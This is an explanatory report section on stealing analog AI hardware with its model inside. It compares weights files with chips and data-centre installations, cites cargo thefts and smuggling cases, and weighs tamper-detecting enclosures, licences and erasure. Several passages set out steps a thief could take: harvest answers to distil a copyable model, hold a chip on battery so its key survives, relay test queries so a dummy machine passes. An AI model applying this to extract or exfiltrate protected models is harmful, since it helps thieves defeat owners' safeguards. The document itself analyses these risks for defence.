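Someone who has stolen a digital model's weights needs only the architecture and some computing power to use the model without restrictions or monitoring, as RAND points out. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. The thief can run as many copies as they can pay for, whereas a stolen device provides only one.

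| | Weights file | Pocket-sized chip | Data-centre installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief gets | Unlimited copies | One working unit | One working model, if it survives the move |
| What the owner loses | Nothing physical | One unit out of many | Possibly the only instance |
| When the owner notices | Perhaps never | Perhaps never, if the thief bought it | Usually at once, if customers are using it |
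| Transport | A network connection or a small drive | A pocket | One or more trucks |
| Power and cooling | Ordinary rented computers | A battery | A dedicated supply and cooling system |
| Expertise | Running AI software | Following the manual | Reinstalling and recalibrating the hardware |

The last column is inference, because nobody has built a large analog installation.

### Pocket-sized chips

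A thief can usually buy an edge chip instead of stealing it. The maker then gets paid and has no reason to investigate. The chip is also easy to power. POLYN's speech detector uses about 34 millionths of a watt, so a coin cell holding 0.6 watt-hours could run it for about two years.

The single-copy limit offers little protection here, since anyone who wants a hundred working units can buy a hundred. It mainly hinders counterfeiters who want to make them more cheaply, but they can still query and measure a chip they have bought.

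Military devices are not for sale, but an enemy may capture one. Lillis and colleagues suggest that memristor chips could help identify radio signals as friendly or hostile, and they mention a report that Iran captured a US drone by jamming its sensors and feeding it false GPS coordinates. An enemy with a captured memristor chip could search for signals that fool it. Device binding might help a little, because in simulations by Huang, Jiang and Yu, misleading images designed for one chip worked less well on chips with other converter offsets.

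### A data-centre installation

At the density of the IBM and Micron chip, a trillion weights would fit on about three silicon wafers, small enough to carry in a briefcase. To use them, the thief would also need the digital processors that do the rest of the computation, the wiring between the chips, the power supplies and the cooling.

The machine might also work less well after the move. In the resistive memory that Bommana and colleagues measured, strongly conducting cells lost roughly 0.4% of their conductance per degree, so a room 10 degrees warmer would lower their conductance by about 4%. A single correction factor could compensate for the part of that loss common to all the cells. Drift also continues during transport, and the thief may not have the records that the owner uses to correct it. The thief could instead run a fixed set of inputs through the machine on the first day, save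 the outputs, and use them later to retune it.

Analog hardware's low energy use helps the thief, because a machine that needs less power and cooling is easier to house and hide.

### A private supply of answers

A thief can also use a captured device to generate training data for another model. Because the thief controls access, the owner can't check accounts, limit the number of questions, hide the reasoning or alter the answers, and has no logs to inspect.

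The thief can also repeat a question thousands of times to average out the noise, record the device's power use, and look for a test mode that reaches individual layers. Preparing a chip for an electron microscope destroys it, so a careful thief would collect the answers first, then try the built-in readers, and use the microscope last.

As an illustration, suppose a stolen device handles 10 exchanges a second. Collecting 16 million, the total that Anthropic alleges for three Chinese firms, would take

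16,000,000 / 10 = 1,600,000 seconds, or about 18.5 days.

The speed is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The hypothetical slow chip in the section on distillation, which takes 10 seconds per answer, would need five years. A large installation would probably process many prompts at once, but nobody has measured one.

The thief can use the device's answers to train a digital student model, which is an ordinary file that anyone can copy. The single-copy limit might therefore last only a few weeks, plus training time. To train the student further, the thief can keep querying the device, which would produce about 315 million exchanges in a year at the same speed.

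Recovering the machine wouldn't undo this, because the thief would still have its answers.

### Thefts from trucks and warehouses

There appears to be no public case of anyone stealing an analog device for the model inside it. Thieves do steal conventional AI hardware, and in large quantities:

| Date | What disappeared |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | More than $7 million of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse |
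| July 2025 | About $15 million of semiconductors and Apple products from a truck shipment in Reno, Nevada |
| April 2026 | 34,560 optical cables and 96 network switch modules on the way from Mississippi to Texas |
| June 2026 | $13 million of server equipment bound for Georgia |
| June 2026 | About $10 million of server rack parts bound for Texas |

The first two cases come from Rogelberg's *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (2026), and the third comes from TechSpot. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, which summarizes an NBC investigation, covers the two June cases. It also reports a $38 million theft in Reno this year and a total of over $100 million since June.

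Guards did not prevent the two June thefts. In each case, a car struck the escort vehicle and the trailer drove on, according to IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*. One of the escort teams included off-duty police officers. WIRED reported what appear to be the same attacks. It could not confirm them with five law enforcement agencies, but two freight security specialists backed the account, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*.

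Owners may not notice such a theft for some time. The tracking app for the Texas shipment apparently showed false coordinates. A cargo crime specialist told Truck News that thieves also send customers AI-generated pictures of a broken-down truck to explain a delay (*AI demand — and tactics — drive surge in cargo theft*). After the 2025 Reno theft, the authorities took two weeks to find the trailer, and it was empty. The device in the example above would have answered about 12 million questions in that time if the thief had set it up immediately.

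Trackers sometimes work. In June 2026, one that was still transmitting led investigators to a trailer of stolen copper wire near Chicago, and they found a second stolen trailer at the same yard (Kundu, *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware*).

Some of the published totals are doubtful. Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses* quotes the security firm Overhaul as claiming that thefts of more than $30 million happen weekly, which would come to at least $390 million a quarter. But Guthrie's *Fewer cargo thefts, bigger losses* reports that Verisk CargoNet, which tracks cargo crime, estimated losses from all cargo theft between July and September at $230.1 million, and that only 20 of the incidents involved computers. Even allowing for unreported thefts, the weekly figure looks too high.

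These cases show that criminals can take valuable machines even from a guarded truck, but the thieves wanted hardware to resell. An Nvidia DGX B300 server sells for about $550,000 in the United States and more than $1.1 million in China, because American export controls restrict its sale and it can run almost any model. A device-bound machine runs one model until someone reprograms it, so it would attract fewer buyers.

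An analog chip programmed at the factory can be stolen in transit with its weights inside, whereas the owner of a digital model can ship empty servers and load the weights after installation. The owner of a large device-bound model can avoid this risk by training the machine in the building where it will run.

### Diversion and dummy machines

Buyers also divert hardware by lying about where it will go. This is smuggling rather than theft, because the manufacturer gets paid, but it shows how much equipment can move without the authorities noticing.

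In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. Prosecutors say about $510 million of servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, Converge Digest reports. One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. The company's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

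The indictment says Sun helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 so that a US inspector would believe the real ones were still in storage, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The real ones had already gone to China. So the loss of a large machine isn't always obvious, especially if it's an unused spare.

An owner could check that a stored analog model hasn't been swapped for a dummy by sending it test questions, which a dummy couldn't answer. However, a thief could relay the questions to the stolen machine or have a good simulation answer them.

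States may be among the buyers. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced charges against Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the Chinese government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of export-controlled technology. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. No court has yet tested these allegations.

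### Seizure, coercion and covert use

A state can avoid moving a large machine by seizing the building that houses it. It then has the power supply, the cooling, the calibration records and perhaps the staff. The owner would notice immediately but could do little without a way to erase the model.

A state can also intercept a small device without keeping it. Customs officers could hold a package for a few days, measure the chip and send it on. By the earlier estimate, one built-in reader could read 100 million cells in 10 seconds, so the owner might notice only a late delivery.

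Someone who has the machine but can't operate it may threaten or bribe the engineers, who know the passwords and the calibration routine. No public case appears to involve coercing staff into handing over an AI device. But the cargo thefts suggest that criminals can find willing insiders, since investigators believe the drivers took part in the two escort attacks. David Warrick of Overhaul told Rogelberg that crime groups have infiltrated the supply chain among both drivers and warehouse operators.

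The theft that is hardest to notice is to leave the device in place and use it secretly. An insider or an intruder with control of the machine could send it extra prompts and store the answers. Nothing would be missing, just as nothing is missing after someone copies a file. If the device in the example handles 10 exchanges a second and the thief uses 5% of its time, collecting 16 million exchanges would take about a year, and collecting the 5,000 answers in the Shanghai project would take less than three hours. The owner could catch this by comparing the number of calculations the hardware has performed with the number customers have paid for, as long as the thief can't alter either record.

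### Enclosures that detect tampering

Hardware security modules, the sealed processors that store encryption keys for banks and other organizations, already defend against physical capture. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose similar enclosures for AI processors, mainly so that countries could verify agreements about AI. They say such enclosures have protected security processors for more than 20 years.

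A thin conductor runs through the walls of the enclosure, and a circuit constantly measures its resistance or capacitance. Drilling or cutting the wall changes the measurement and triggers an alarm. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors and alarm running when someone unplugs the device, and losing battery power also triggers the alarm. When the alarm is triggered, the device deletes its secret keys and can disable itself permanently.

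When Petrie and colleagues wrote their report, IBM and Private Machines were selling products certified at level 4, the highest level of the US standard FIPS 140-3. AI processors are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that moving 700 watts through 2 centimetres of copper would leave the processor 42 °C hotter than the outside. An analog chip that uses less power would be easier to enclose.

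Based on published research, they consider the best enclosures very difficult to defeat, but they don't know whether a state could defeat one or what it would cost per device. Their full design was still a proposal. They were building a prototype, but did not intend it to meet all of the design's security requirements.

### Keys and licences held elsewhere

An owner can also make the device depend on something the thief doesn't have. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a processor could stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence, for example every three months. They also suggest requiring several parties to sign any change to the processor's rules, so that coercing one person would not be enough to change them.

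A three-month licence is far too long to prevent distillation. At 10 exchanges a second, a device stolen just after a renewal would give about 78 million answers before it stopped. A daily licence would reduce this to 864,000, which is still plenty to copy a single skill. Shorter licences also make the owner more dependent on a reliable connection, since a missed renewal stops the service.

The key in Huang and colleagues' row-shuffling design disappears when the power goes off, so unplugging the machine would lock it. A thief could keep a small chip powered with a battery during the move, but doing the same for an entire data-centre installation would be much harder.

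A licence or key protects only what depends on it. If the weights are readable in the cells, a thief who gets through the enclosure can still measure them after the licence has expired.

### Erasing an analog model

A digital device can make its encrypted weights useless by deleting a key of a few hundred bits. The owner can keep the encrypted weights and a spare key in separate places and restore the model later. An analog array can't stay encrypted, so an analog device has to change the cells themselves to make its weights useless.

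At the write times Cai and colleagues give, overwriting 11 million cells one at a time would take about 1 second in resistive memory and 5 seconds in phase-change memory. A trillion cells would take 28 hours and nearly 5 days, respectively. A thousand circuits writing at once would cut this to between 2 and 7 minutes, which may still be long enough for a prepared thief to cut the power. Flash memory would be faster because it can erase whole blocks of cells together.

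Erasing only part of the model may not be enough. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that a thief can repair badly distorted weights with a little training.

Petrie and colleagues also describe ways to disable the processor itself. One is to spread thousands or millions of tiny one-time switches through the chip and set them all when the alarm goes off, so that the multiplication circuits stop working. On an analog chip, this could disable the converters but leave the weights readable in the cells, like the data in the damaged airbag memory. Another is to pack the chip with nanothermite, which would destroy it with heat. This would probably destroy the cells too, but Petrie and colleagues warn that it could complicate manufacturing and be dangerous if badly designed.

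### The cost of a false alarm

When a device is stolen, the owner has already lost the machine, so erasure only removes the chance of getting a working model back. False alarms do much more harm if the device holds the only instance of the model. Petrie and colleagues give no false-alarm rate and say it will depend on how designers adjust the sensors.

Suppose a model would cost $100 million to retrain, and its enclosure has a 1% chance each year of erasing it in a false alarm. The owner would lose an average of $1 million a year. If the chance of theft is 0.1% a year, erasure is worth this cost only if it would prevent more than $1 billion of harm per theft. Stealing a model that could help someone build weapons might cause that much harm, but stealing one that sorts photographs is very unlikely to.

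Large installations make the problem worse. If a model is spread over 1,000 chips, each in its own enclosure with the same 1% risk, the owner should expect about 10 false alarms a year. Each one would destroy a thousandth of the weights, which the owner would have to retrain. A single large enclosure would have fewer false alarms, but one could erase all the weights. The shared enclosure would also make repairs difficult, and Petrie and colleagues note that AI processors fail frequently.

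An attacker might also set off the alarm on purpose. Petrie and colleagues list resistance to this as a design requirement, because an attacker could otherwise disable many devices at once. If a model has no backup, a rival or an extortionist could get what they want by credibly threatening to drill into the enclosure, without stealing anything.

The owner could train a second device at another site, using the first as its teacher. Losing one machine would then be expensive, but the owner would still have a working model. But the owner would also have two machines to guard, and a thief would need to capture only one.
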